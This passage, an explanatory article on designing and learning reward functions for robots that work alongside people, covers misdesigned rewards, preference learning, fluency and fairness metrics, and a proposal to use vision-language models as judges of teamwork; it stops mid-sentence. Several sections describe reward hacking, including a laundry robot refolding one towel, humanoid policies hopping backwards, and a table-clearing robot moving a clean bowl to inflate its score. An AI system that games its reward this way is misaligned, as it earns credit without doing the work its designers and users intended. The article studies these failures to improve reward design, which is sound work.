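# Learning a robot's reward function for teamwork from foundation-model judgements

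## What is a reward function, and why is it hard to write one?

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what happens. A robot trained by reinforcement learning tries actions, receives these numbers, and gradually changes its behaviour to make their total over time as large as possible. Engineers choose the rule instead of programming the movements, and they call this work reward design. It is difficult for most tasks in the physical world, and harder when the robot shares the task with a person, because a good partner does more than finish the job.

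### Folding laundry as a learning problem

A robot and a person are folding a basket of laundry at the same table. The *state* describes the situation at one moment, including which garments are still in the basket, which are on the folded pile, and where the person's hands and the robot's gripper are. An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as picking up a towel, holding one end of a sheet or waiting. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. An *episode* is the folding of one basket from start to finish, and a *trajectory* is the record of that episode as a sequence of states and actions.

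After every step the reward function returns a number. Suppose it gives 1 for each garment that joins the folded pile. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, so a basket of ten garments brings a return of 10. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write the return of a trajectory $\tau$ as

$$G(\tau)=r_1+r_2+\dots+r_{T-1}.$$

Each $r_t=R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ is the reward for one step, which may depend on the state $s_t$, the action $a_t$ and the next state $s_{t+1}$. The measure of a policy $\pi$ is its expected return, $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[G(\tau)]$, and the learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest $J$. Many algorithms also shrink later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that folding a shirt now counts for more than folding it in ten minutes.

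This reward function is flawed because it gives a reward of 10 for the basket whether the partners split the work or the robot pulls every shirt out of the person's hands. In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Evaluating Collaborative Norms*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) start from the same example, a household robot that helps with the washing several times a week for months or years. They point out that nobody would prefer a teammate that takes over the whole task or does redundant work.

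Teamwork can be modelled as a two-player Markov decision process, $\langle S, A, T, R\rangle$. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends on the present state and actions, not on earlier history.) $S$ is the set of states. $A = A_1 \times A_2$ is the set of joint actions, each of which pairs one action from each partner. For example, the robot holds the sheet while the person folds it. The transition function $T$ determines which state follows from a state and a joint action. The team reward $R: S \to \mathbb{R}$ assigns each state a single number, shared by both partners.

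The designer can program only one of the two players, the robot. Another difficulty is that $R$ depends only on the state, and at the end of the episode the pile looks the same whoever folded it. $R$ can therefore reward sharing the work only if the state includes a record of it, such as the number of garments each partner has folded or the seconds the person has spent waiting. The designer has to think of that record and add it to the state.

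### Where written rewards go wrong

Most hand-written rewards are weighted sums. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that has not yet gone through peer review, gives the usual form as

$$r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r_{k,t},$$

where each $r_{k,t}$ measures one feature of what happens at time $t$ and $w_k$ is its weight. For the laundry the features might be garments folded, neatness, elapsed time and the distance between the gripper and the person's hands. The designer must pick the features, give each the right sign and set the weights so that they settle conflicts sensibly: how much slower may the robot be in order to keep clear of the person? A feature that the designer forgets has, in effect, a weight of zero. The learned policy will then trade it away for the smallest gain in anything else.

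Weights that each look reasonable can produce absurd preferences together. Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, ten of them in detail. For those ten, they compared the return for a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with the return for a car that stays parked. They could calculate this for nine of the reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return. The same thing can happen at the table. If a robot gets 1 point per garment and loses 5 for striking the person's arm, a robot that folds ten garments and strikes once earns 5, while a robot that stands still earns 0.

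They then asked how rarely a car must crash for each reward function to score driving above staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine allowed a crash rate about 2,000 times the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.) Designers keep such penalties low because an unskilled policy that is penalised heavily for every collision may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues would rather start from a better policy, or raise the penalty step by step during training, than leave a lenient penalty in the definition of the task. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a related check, a metric of how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviour matches a stakeholder's. The metric can mislead if the stakeholder's stated preferences are not the real ones.

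A reward that states the goal accurately can be slow to learn from. If the reward arrives only when the basket is empty, a robot that starts by moving at random will almost never receive it. Designers therefore add hints, a practice known as reward shaping, and Knox and colleagues found such hints in 13 of the 19 publications. One reward function penalised lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who behaves unpredictably. A theorem shows that, under suitable conditions, hints do not change the best policy if they equal the change in a score that the designer assigns to every state. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* points out that the theorem does not provide a way to choose a useful score.

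*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without doing what the reward's designer wanted. The textbook example is a vacuum cleaner that earns points for collecting dust, so it ejects the dust and collects it again. Another is a boat in a racing game that circles to gather points and never finishes the race. A laundry robot that earns 1 point per fold could spend all afternoon folding and shaking out the same towel. Knox and colleagues object to the term because it implies the learner is at fault, when it has correctly optimised a flawed function.

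In practice, designers find such flaws by trial and error. They write a reward function, train a policy, watch it and adjust the reward function's weights. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. This can overfit the reward function to one learning algorithm, one length of training and the situations the designer happened to watch.

Language models have since taken over part of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes the reward function as code, a simulator trains policies on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. These rewards typically far outperform hand-written ones, but the process is still trial and error, and a high score does not guarantee the intended behaviour. On the walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 trained policies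 earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two scripted policies reached comparable totals, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place. In a simulated care task, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

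Only two people rated the recordings, both of whom co-wrote the paper, so their ratings are weak evidence for anything subtle, though few would dispute their verdict on backwards hopping. Their scores correlated at 0.83 for whether the robot had completed the task and at 0.54 for whether it had done so naturally. People seem to agree less about how an action is done than about its result, which matters for teamwork because collaborative norms are mostly about how things are done.

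### A written reward as evidence

A reward function can also work in every situation its designer tested and still fail in a new one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function in a world that contains only dirt and grass. After deployment, the robot encounters lava, to which the reward function assigns an arbitrary value, so the robot may drive straight into it.

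Their remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. They call it the *proxy* and assume that the reward of a trajectory $\xi$ is a weighted sum of its features, $w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$. Alice has true weights $w^*$ in mind and writes down proxy weights $\tilde w$. The robot assumes that she was likely to choose $\tilde w$ to the extent that it leads to good behaviour, by her true standards, in the training world $\tilde M$ that she was thinking of:

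$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,]\big).$$

The expectation is over the trajectories that the proxy would produce in $\tilde M$, and $\beta$ represents how competent a designer the robot assumes Alice to be. The robot then inverts the formula with Bayes' rule to get a probability for every possible $w^*$. No trajectory in the training world touches lava, so a large penalty for lava explains Alice's choice as well as no penalty does, and the robot remains uncertain about the lava she overlooked. To plan cautiously, it samples plausible weights and picks the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward across the sample.

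In small grid worlds, this cautious robot avoided lava that a robot taking the proxy literally would cross, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. Both robots did worse when a classifier first had to assign each patch of ground to one of the known terrain types. The classifier was fairly likely to label some of the lava as the target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot had to use a weighted sum of features to explain behaviour planned on terrain that the classifier had already sorted. The designers in these experiments were simulated, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list further limits. Caution makes the robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones, the calculation requires it to solve a planning problem repeatedly, and the available features must be able to express the true reward. The last limit matters most for teamwork. If nothing in the robot's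 data reflects how long the person has been waiting, the robot cannot recover that information by inferring weights.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses the same inference to choose which environment to show the designer next. The paper describes reward design as a series of rounds in which the designer writes a reward function for a few environments, eventually meets one where it fails, and revises it. Rather than wait for a failure, the robot searches a large collection of possible environments for the one where the designer's answer would most reduce its uncertainty about $w^*$. The designer sees the behavior that the current reward function would produce there and writes a new reward function.

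The researchers tested the idea on a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane. The reward function had six features, including speed, steering effort and closeness to other cars. With simulated designers, the method reached good rewards faster than choosing environments at random or by how crowded they were. A nearly empty road with two other cars was informative because the current reward function caused a crash there. They also asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. The method led to the fewest violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, in environments the experts had not worked on. In some of its most informative cases, the car broke none of the seven violation rules but narrowly missed an obstacle, which the experts disliked.

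Zhao and colleagues cite He and Dragan to support their claim that the norms of good collaboration are hard to define through reward design. The support is indirect, because He and Dragan studied driving. They show that experts need several rounds to design a reward even with six known features and human drivers who keep a constant speed. A person working at a laundry table is less predictable, and there is no agreed list of features for that task. He and Dragan's method also needs a simulator or a learned model of the environments, and for teamwork either one would have to include a believable person.

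### Learning the reward from people

The older approach is to learn the reward function from people instead of writing it. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a person demonstrates the task and an algorithm looks for a reward function that would make the demonstration optimal, or nearly so. Usually many reward functions fit the same demonstration, so the algorithm needs a further rule to pick one. People also can't demonstrate some behaviour, such as how to move a robot with many joints and a body unlike ours. Demonstrating teamwork takes more effort, because somebody has to play the robot's part well alongside a second person.

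Recognising good behaviour is often easier than producing it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. They trained a neural network reward function to predict these choices while training the policy on the network's output. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. With about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour with no obvious formula for the reward. People also found it easier to compare clips consistently than to score them.

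Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, and the experiments needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, with 5,500 comparisons for each Atari game. People also have to keep making comparisons as the policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the goal, and a policy for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. For a robot partner, each new batch of comparisons would also require new episodes with a person in them. The clips would have to be longer, and so take longer to judge, because two seconds of video cannot show whether two people shared a basket of laundry fairly.

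*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats learning the objective as part of the teamwork. It models a human and a robot as players in a game where both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^{H}, a^{R}; \theta)$, but only the human knows $\theta$, the parameter that specifies what she wants. The robot has to infer $\theta$ from her actions. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee itself. Because the robot's usefulness depends on what it has learned, both players benefit when the human acts informatively and the robot pays attention.

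Their office example shows why this differs from watching an expert. A person wants paperclips and staples, and values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$. She can make two items. The robot watches her, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.49, she very slightly prefers staples. Working only for herself, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that saw two staples would infer a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she made one of each, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. She would lose 0.02 on her own items and gain 4.1 on the robot's. The most efficient demonstration often teaches the robot poorly. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn objectives, instructive demonstrations beat expert ones on every measure.

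Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a simplification, but finding the best pair of policies is still computationally hard. They also assume that the two players can agree in advance on how to interpret each other's behaviour, which they concede is infeasible with a real person. A wrong guess about how to interpret the person can do harm. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a robot which takes a teaching human's behaviour at face value does better than a robot which expects teaching from a human who is just doing the task.

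Zhao and colleagues cite this framework and argue that a robot could still take over the task even if human preferences fully specified its reward function. This is true if the preferences concern only the state of the laundry. In the cooperative game, however, the reward may depend on both players' actions, so $\theta$ could in principle include a person's wish to do half the folding. In practice, somebody must still supply a set of possible objectives that contains such wishes, and the robot must infer them from one person's behaviour, starting with very little information.

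### What foundation models could add

A *foundation model* is a large model trained on broad data that can be used for many different tasks. A *language model* learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it answer questions, follow instructions and write code. A *vision-language model* takes images or video together with text, so a user can show it a picture of the laundry table and ask which of the two partners is waiting. These models were not trained to produce reward functions, but they have learned from a lot of what people write and show about working together, and a designer can give them instructions or questions in ordinary words.

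*Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* describes a gap between understanding an instruction and measuring whether a robot has followed it. "Keep the object stable" is clear English, but in a simulator it could refer to the object's tilt, the contact force, its visible motion or some mixture of these. "Don't crowd your partner" is no easier to measure. A model that turns such a phrase into code has to choose features and weights, so it faces the same difficulties as a human designer. The alternative is to let the model look at the robot's behaviour and judge it directly.

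Zhao and colleagues propose showing a vision-language model recordings of pairs of partners at work and asking it which pair worked together better. If the model's answers agree with people's, they could replace many human comparisons, and a robot could use them to learn a reward function for teamwork, which nobody has managed to write down.

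## What do fluency, equitability and safety mean when a robot works with a person?

Zhao and colleagues want the model to rate each recording for fluency, equitability, safety and efficiency. Efficiency is the easiest to check, since it only takes a stopwatch to compare how fast two teams clear a table. Each of the other three covers several things that a designer has to measure separately, and the measurements do not always match what people report about the work.

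### Fluency as timing

People who have cooked together for years pass each other pans without asking and rarely get in each other's way. The roboticist Guy Hoffman calls this quality fluency. In his 2007 MIT doctoral thesis, *Ensemble*, he looked for ways to overcome the "stop-and-go rigidity" of robots that work with people. In *Evaluating Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019), he defined fluency as the "coordinated meshing of joint activities between members of a well-synchronized team" and set out four objective measures of it. *Designing for gender, age & proficiency*, a 2026 study of industrial work with robots, still lists these four as the common measures.

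Suppose a task lasts $T$ seconds. Let $h(t)$ be 1 when the person is active at time $t$ and 0 when she is not, and let $r(t)$ do the same for the robot. Engineers often express the measures as shares of total task time, as *Cyber-Physical Testbed for Human-Robot Collaborative Task Planning and Execution* (2019) does:

$$\text{human idle time}=\frac1T\int_0^T (1-h)\,dt,\qquad \text{robot idle time}=\frac1T\int_0^T (1-r)\,dt,$$

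$$\text{concurrent activity}=\frac1T\int_0^T h\,r\,dt,\qquad \text{functional delay}=\frac1T\sum_k (s_k-e_k).$$

In the last formula, $e_k$ is the moment when one partner finishes a step that the other depends on, and $s_k$ is the moment when the other begins the next step. The delay can be negative. *MAD-TN* (Isaacson, Rice and Boerkoel, 2019) explains this with a packaging task in which the person seals a box and the robot delivers it. The delay is positive if the robot starts after she has finished sealing, and negative if it anticipates her and starts earlier. Adding up the delays can hide a problem, because a robot that is three seconds late at one handover and three seconds early at the next has a total delay of zero.

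Isaacson and colleagues propose two more measures. Concurrent inactivity is the time when both partners are idle, which they regard as the worst case for efficiency. Resource delay is the time from when a partner is ready to use an object until the object becomes available. It is positive when the robot reaches for a package that the person is still holding, and negative when the package is available before the robot arrives.

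These measures overlap. At any moment zero, one or two partners are idle, and averaging over the task gives

$$\text{human idle}+\text{robot idle}=1+\text{concurrent inactivity}-\text{concurrent activity}.$$

A team can therefore raise its concurrent activity only by cutting somebody's idle time or by spending more time with both partners idle. The same definitions link fluency to speed. If $W$ is the total number of seconds that the two partners spend active, then

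$$T=\frac{W}{2-\text{human idle}-\text{robot idle}}.$$

For a fixed amount of work $W$, less idle time means an earlier finish. But a robot that does unnecessary things increases $W$ and cuts its own idle time without helping the team finish sooner. *Trends of Human-Robot Collaboration in Industry Contexts* notes that Hoffman's measures consider only when the partners are active, not what they are doing.

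A robot can also reduce delays by acting before it is sure what the person will do. In *Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency*, Hoffman and Breazeal (2007) designed a robot that weighs its confidence in a prediction against the risk of acting on it. Their analysis predicted it would be more efficient than a robot that only reacts. A wrong guess wastes time, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

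Even deciding who is idle requires some knowledge of the task. *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023) counted people as stalling only when they stood still although they could have moved. A motion sensor could have detected the stillness, but not whether the person had anything to do. Two members of the research team labelled the videos by eye. They agreed closely on the videos they both labelled, allowing for differences of up to a second (Cohen's kappa was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

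Concurrent activity also depends on the type of task, so a value of 50% may be good for one job and poor for another. *Grip-that-there* (2021) compared ways of dividing work between a person and a robot. For every method but one, concurrent activity was higher when the partners' steps depended on each other than when they could work separately, even though dependent steps need more coordination. The researchers explained that the robot took longer over each action than the person did, which left fewer chances to work at the same time on the separate task.

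### What people experience as fluent

Hoffman compared his measures with people's opinions. According to Isaacson and colleagues, his participants watched videos of a simulated person and robot taking turns to move objects, then answered questions about how fluent the work looked. Functional delay correlated most strongly with their ratings. Human idle time also correlated with them, but robot idle time and concurrent activity did not.

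Viewers found the work more fluent when the person was idle for longer, although researchers usually assume that a fluent team has little idle time. Hoffman tentatively suggested that the viewers saw the person's chance to rest as a good thing.

A pause that looks restful to an observer may feel tedious to the person doing the work. In *Physiological Indicators of Fluency and Engagement during Sequential and Simultaneous Modes* (2023), 24 participants sorted materials with a robot, either in turns or at the same time. They found simultaneous work more fluent and engaging, mainly because they spent less time idle. The two experiments used different tasks, so taking part may not fully explain the difference in their results.

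*Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* (Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues, 2023) repeated Hoffman's test with five sets of three videos of a real robot arm. Four sets were each designed to vary one measure, and the fifth to vary two. About 50 online participants watched each set and rated every video on Hoffman's eight statements, such as "the human-robot team worked fluently together". For 33 of the 40 combinations of statement and set, the evidence was against any difference in ratings between the videos.

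The clearest difference came from the set of videos in which concurrent activity rose from 28% to 49% of the task and concurrent inactivity fell from 5% to 3%. Participants agreed more strongly that the team worked fluently, with a Bayes factor of 18. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if the videos made a difference than if they did not, and Weiss and colleagues treat values above 10 as strong evidence. By the identity above, the partners' combined idle time must have fallen from about 77% to 55% of the task length, so the experiment can't show whether viewers responded to more shared activity or to less idle time. The evidence that functional delay affected ratings was very weak. It appeared in only two statements, about whether the robot was uncooperative and whether it contributed to fluency, with Bayes factors of about 1.5.

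Human idle time affected only how important the person seemed to the team. But the person was idle for between 73% and 86% of the time in all three videos, so this was a weak test of how viewers would react to a person who is busy most of the time.

The questionnaire meets six of thirteen criteria (46%) in HRI Scale Database's *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), part of a catalogue that reviews questionnaires for human-robot research. The reviewers found that its statements do not capture fluency as Hoffman defined it. Several are about whether the robot was unintelligent, untrustworthy or committed to the team's success. These are opinions about the robot more than about timing, since someone might distrust a robot whose timing was perfect.

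### Three meanings of a fair share

Zhao and colleagues call teamwork equitable when partners with similar abilities make contributions of similar size, though "contribution" could mean several things. They cite a 2022 education conference paper by Andrew Moffat and colleagues, which is a protocol for a literature review on whether effective teams are equitable. This is weak support for a norm about robots.

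Equitability can mean equal effort, where the gap between the person's effort $e_H$ and the robot's effort $e_R$ is $|e_H-e_R|$. No single unit measures both a person's fatigue and the work of a robot's motors, so engineers use substitutes. *Cyber-Physical Testbed for Human-Robot Collaborative Task Planning and Execution* counts the actions each partner performs, so carrying a spoon to the sink counts as much as carrying a full pot.

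Another is effort in proportion to ability. Let $c_H$ and $c_R$ be the number of items that each partner moves, and $k_H$ and $k_R$ the number that each can comfortably move in a minute. The gap is then

$$\left|\frac{c_H}{k_H}-\frac{c_R}{k_R}\right|.$$

In an invented example, a person with limited use of one arm can move two items a minute and a robot can move six. If each moves eight of the 16 items on a table, she works for four minutes, while the robot finishes in 80 seconds and then waits. If she moves four and the robot moves twelve, both finish in two minutes.

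This explains why Zhao and colleagues exempt teams in which the person has a disability or the robot has limited capabilities. An equal split would require the person to struggle through half the work, or the robot to do things it can't. Mokios and Maniadakis describe a planner that accounts for such differences by matching tasks to each partner's skills for the benefit of the team. But a person's abilities do not determine what she wants to do. Someone recovering from an injury may want to carry more than a planner would assign her, because she needs the practice.

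Fairness can also mean equal benefit, which is a useful idea when a robot serves several people. It makes little sense to compare the robot's benefit with a person's, because the robot gains nothing from a clear table. One could measure each person's benefit as the effort she would have needed alone minus the effort she needed with the robot, then compare these savings across the household. A robot that splits the work evenly with whoever calls it first could still be unfair to everyone else in the house.

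Equal contributions may also have side effects. Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Anticipatory Perceptual Simulation for Human-Robot Joint Practice*, tested a robot that learned to anticipate its partner over repeated rounds of a joint task. The person and the robot contributed at increasingly similar rates. Compared with people whose robot did not anticipate, participants reported a more fluent team but also blamed and belittled themselves more. Some apparently felt they were the weaker partner, even though the gap in contribution had narrowed.

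### Safety and readable motion

In the proposal, a safe robot keeps out of the person's workspace unless the shared task requires it to enter. Standards and force limits deal with injury more directly, but this norm also covers a robot that is constantly in the way without ever touching anyone.

The simplest safety measure is a count of intrusions. An intrusion begins whenever $d(t)$, the smallest distance between the robot and the person, drops below a chosen threshold. *Cyber-Physical Testbed for Human-Robot Collaborative Task Planning and Execution* counts collisions this way, so its "collisions" include close approaches without contact. A distance threshold ignores speed and purpose. Within the threshold, a gripper moving slowly towards a plate counts the same as one moving quickly past the person's face, and every direct handover counts as an intrusion even though the robot has to come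 close to do it.

Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, account for speed by using inverse time-to-collision. Time-to-collision is the distance divided by the speed at which the gap closes. A robot 40 centimetres away that approaches at 20 centimetres a second would arrive in two seconds, which gives an inverse of 0.5 per second. If it approached twice as fast from the same distance, the inverse would double.

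They treat psychological safety separately and measure it with a questionnaire. Of the 20 publications they reviewed on robots that learn from human feedback, only one measured perceived safety. In their own virtual-reality experiment, participants gave feedback on how a robot moved around them. Feedback that participants gave at moments of their own choosing captured their sense of safety better than feedback the system asked for. The timing of feedback can evidently affect how somebody judges an approach.

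Zhao and colleagues also want the robot's actions to be legible and predictable, so that the person can plan her part. Robohub's *planning robot motions that humans can relate to* describes motion as legible when an observer can work out the goal from the movement, and predictable when an observer who knows the goal can foresee the movement.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, model both on the assumption that observers expect efficient movement. Let $C(\xi)$ be the cost of a path $\xi$, such as its length. The most predictable path to a goal $G$ is the one with the lowest cost. A legible path makes the goal probable in the observer's eyes as early as possible. In outline, the robot looks for

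$$\xi_{\text{pred}}=\arg\min_\xi C(\xi),\qquad \xi_{\text{leg}}=\arg\max_\xi \int_0^T f(t)\,P(G\mid \xi_{0:t})\,dt.$$

Here $\xi_{0:t}$ is the part of the path the observer has seen by time $t$, and the weight $f(t)$ is larger for earlier moments.

Dragan and colleagues confirmed in experiments that the two properties can conflict. When a salt cellar and a pepper mill stand side by side, the shortest path to the salt looks much like the shortest path to the pepper until the gripper is close. A path that swings wide towards the salt is longer but reveals the goal sooner. A person who has asked for the salt already knows the goal and expects the direct path. But if the robot has chosen the salt itself, the detour helps her to reach for the pepper without a clash.

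The detour can also be too large. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) limited how far the robot could depart from the expected path. Novice users recognised the goal better when the robot stayed within this limit, but motion beyond it confused them and made them less confident about what the robot intended. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) describes a later test on a physical task, in which legible and predictable motion improved performance, made the collaboration more fluent and raised ratings such as trust and comfort.

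### Where teamwork breaks down

Zhao and colleagues decide which behaviour to record using a scheme that Katherine Wilson and colleagues published in 2007 for classifying breakdowns in human teams. It divides them into failures of coordination, cooperation and communication. Zhao and colleagues narrow the scheme to tasks involving objects on a table and plan to collect examples of good and bad coordination, cooperation and communication.

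Coordination depends on every partner contributing accurately and on time. It fails when the person and the robot both reach for the same glass. Communication fails when a partner does not get the right information in time, for instance when the robot can't lift a pan and doesn't signal this. In human teams, cooperation fails when members lack the will to work together and do not anticipate each other's needs. A designer cannot measure a robot's will but can check whether it helps with steps outside its own assignment, as Zhao and colleagues say a cooperative partner does.

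Suppose a robot stands still for ten seconds while a person struggles with a heavy pot. The robot may have the order of the steps wrong, it may have received no signal that she needs help, or its policy may give no value to anything beyond its own half of the table. Each cause needs a different fix, but a penalty on idle time would be the same for all three.

### A reward for clearing the table

Engineers have already built waiting costs into robot planners. *Probabilistic Human Action Prediction and Wait-sensitive Planning for Responsive Human-robot Collaboration* (2013) describes an assembly robot that predicts when the person will need each part and chooses the actions with the lowest expected waiting cost. Clearing a table is less structured than this assembly job, where having the right part at the right time is plainly useful.

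All the numbers in the following example are invented. A person and a robot clear a table in 60 seconds.

- The person scrapes and stacks the plates from 0 to 18 seconds, gathers the cutlery until 36, waits until 48 and wipes the table until 60.
- The robot carries away the glasses from 0 to 15 seconds, waits until 21, carries away the plates until 45 and then stops.

The person is active for 48 seconds and idle for 12, so her idle time is 20%. The robot is active for 39 seconds and idle for 21, so its idle time is 35%. Both work at the same time from 0 to 15 seconds and from 21 to 36 seconds, so concurrent activity is 30 seconds, or 50%. Both are idle for three seconds, or 5%. At the two handovers, the robot starts on the plates three seconds after she has stacked them, and she starts wiping three seconds after it has removed them. The functional delay is therefore six seconds, or 10%.

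Now suppose a designer writes the reward for the whole episode as

$$R=S-a\,I-b\,D-c\,N.$$

$S$ is 100 if the table is clear at the end. $I$ is the partners' combined idle time in seconds, $D$ is the difference between their active times in seconds, and $N$ is the number of intrusions, which the designer defines as approaches within 20 centimetres. The weights are $a=b=1$ and $c=10$. The robot intrudes once, when it reaches across the person to get a glass, so $R=100-33-9-10=48$.

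The table compares this episode with four variations, all of which leave the table clear after 60 seconds.

| What happens | Person idle | Robot idle | Difference in active time | Intrusions | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary episode: she waits once, for 12 seconds | 12 s | 21 s | 9 s | 1 | 48 |
| She stalls 12 times, for a second each | 12 s | 21 s | 9 s | 1 | 48 |
| She spends her wait picking up glasses that the robot has knocked over | 0 s | 21 s | 21 s | 1 | 48 |
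| The robot moves the glasses slowly, taking 21 seconds | 12 s | 15 s | 3 s | 1 | 60 |
| The robot moves a clean bowl back and forth for its last 15 seconds | 12 s | 6 s | 6 s | 1 | 66 |

In the second episode, the robot's arm keeps passing 25 centimetres from her hand, just outside the threshold, and she pulls back each time. Most people would prefer the first episode, where she pauses once to take a sip of water. But every term is the same in both episodes, so they get the same reward whatever the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$. To distinguish them, the designer would need a new term, perhaps for interrupted movements.

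The third episode has the same score because two changes cancel. The robot makes 12 seconds of extra work for her, which removes 12 seconds of idle time but adds 12 seconds to the difference in active time. Different weights would separate this episode from the first, but possibly in the wrong direction. If $b$ were 0.5, the ordinary episode would score 52.5 and the one with the knocked-over glasses would score 58.5.

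The robot with the bowl scores highest although it contributes nothing in its last 15 seconds. Concurrent activity rises from 50% to 70%, robot idle time falls from 35% to 10%, and the other two of Hoffman's measures stay the same. This is the redundant work that Zhao and colleagues warn about, and a learning algorithm trained to maximise the score would be likely to find it. The slow robot is harder to judge, because it earns 12 extra points by taking longer over a job, but a person might prefer slower movements near her hands.

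A designer could respond by counting only useful actions. That would stop the robot with the bowl, but only if somebody has listed which actions are useful. Restacking plates that are already in a pile may or may not be useful, depending on whether they have to fit in a narrow cupboard and whether the person cares.

### What fits in a formula

Designers can write formulas for idle time, delays, counts of actions, speed of approach and anything else that a clock, a camera or a distance sensor can record. They first have to decide which movements count as work, which steps depend on each other and how close is too close. For a fixed assembly job, an engineer can make these decisions once and check them.

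A formula can only partly capture legibility, because it needs a cost $C$ that reflects what the observer expects, and people may differ in what they expect. A fair share of the work is hard to calculate for a similar reason. A robot could estimate how fast someone works from a few episodes, but it could not infer from her speed how much she wants to do.

Other parts depend on the situation at the moment, such as whether the partner is resting or blocked, whether the robot had to come close, and whether its work helped. More measurements can capture some of this. Resource delay, for instance, distinguishes a partner who is ready and waiting for an object from one who is resting. But each new measurement covers only a case the designer has thought of.

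A person watching a video of the second episode would notice the hand pulling back long before she thought of a formula for it. A vision-language model might also detect it, if its input includes those moments. But Zhao and colleagues plan to give the model selected still frames from each video, and a one-second pause can easily fall between two frames.

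## How could a model's comparisons of teamwork become a reward function?

A robot cannot learn much from the answer "the second team worked together better", because it is a single verdict on a whole episode and reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward at every step. Zhao and colleagues planned how to collect such verdicts and check them against people's, but not how to turn them into rewards. Other researchers have a standard method for doing this, and several groups have built rewards from comparisons for robots that work alone.

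### The 2024 plan

Once they have chosen which kinds of good and bad teamwork to show, Zhao and colleagues would film teams of two people and teams of a person and a robot at a table. To get enough variety, they may use confederates, team members they have told how to behave. For example, a confederate could carry on with her own half of the task while her partner struggles.

The raw record of each video contains the states and both partners' actions. From each video the researchers would take $H$ still images, or keyframes, and draw boxes around the objects in them. The vision-language model then receives only

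$$\xi_i=\{s_0,s_1,\dots,s_H\},$$

which leaves out the actions. It has to work out from the images who moved the plate.

For each pair of videos, the model would pick the team that collaborated better and rate fluency, safety, equitability and efficiency numerically. Researchers call a model in this role a *judge*. A *pairwise comparison* is the judge's choice between two episodes, without a score.

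People would then answer the same questions about the same pairs. Zhao and colleagues would measure how often the model and the people agree, ask the people to explain their choices, and check whether the model gave the same reasons. The reasons matter because a model can pick the right episode for an irrelevant reason, such as a tidier table in the last frame. A reward function learned from that model's choices would then reward tidiness.

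The number of questions grows quickly because $n$ episodes form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Forty videos would give 780 pairs, which would take one person 13 hours to judge at a minute per pair. The proposal does not specify how many videos or participants the study would have.

The proposal reports no results. Its stated aim is a reward function, but the method ends with comparing the model to people, and it leaves robots that update their policies from such judgements to future work. The team does not appear to have published results since. Zhao's CV of March 2025 lists the proposal among her workshop papers, and none of the later titles on it describes the results. The abstract of her doctoral thesis, *Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human-Robot Alignment* (2026), doesn't mention the study either. The thesis is about robots that ask people for help when they are uncertain, so her later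 work seems to have kept people as the source of feedback and tried to make fewer demands on them.

### Turning verdicts into rewards

The missing step is familiar to people in the field. Zhao (2024), in *Alignment and Active Learning in HRI*, a lecture on how robots learn from people, used learning from preferences as a case study. The usual approach gives each episode $i$ a total reward $R(i)$. It assumes that the further $R(i)$ exceeds $R(j)$, the more likely the judge is to prefer $i$ to $j$:

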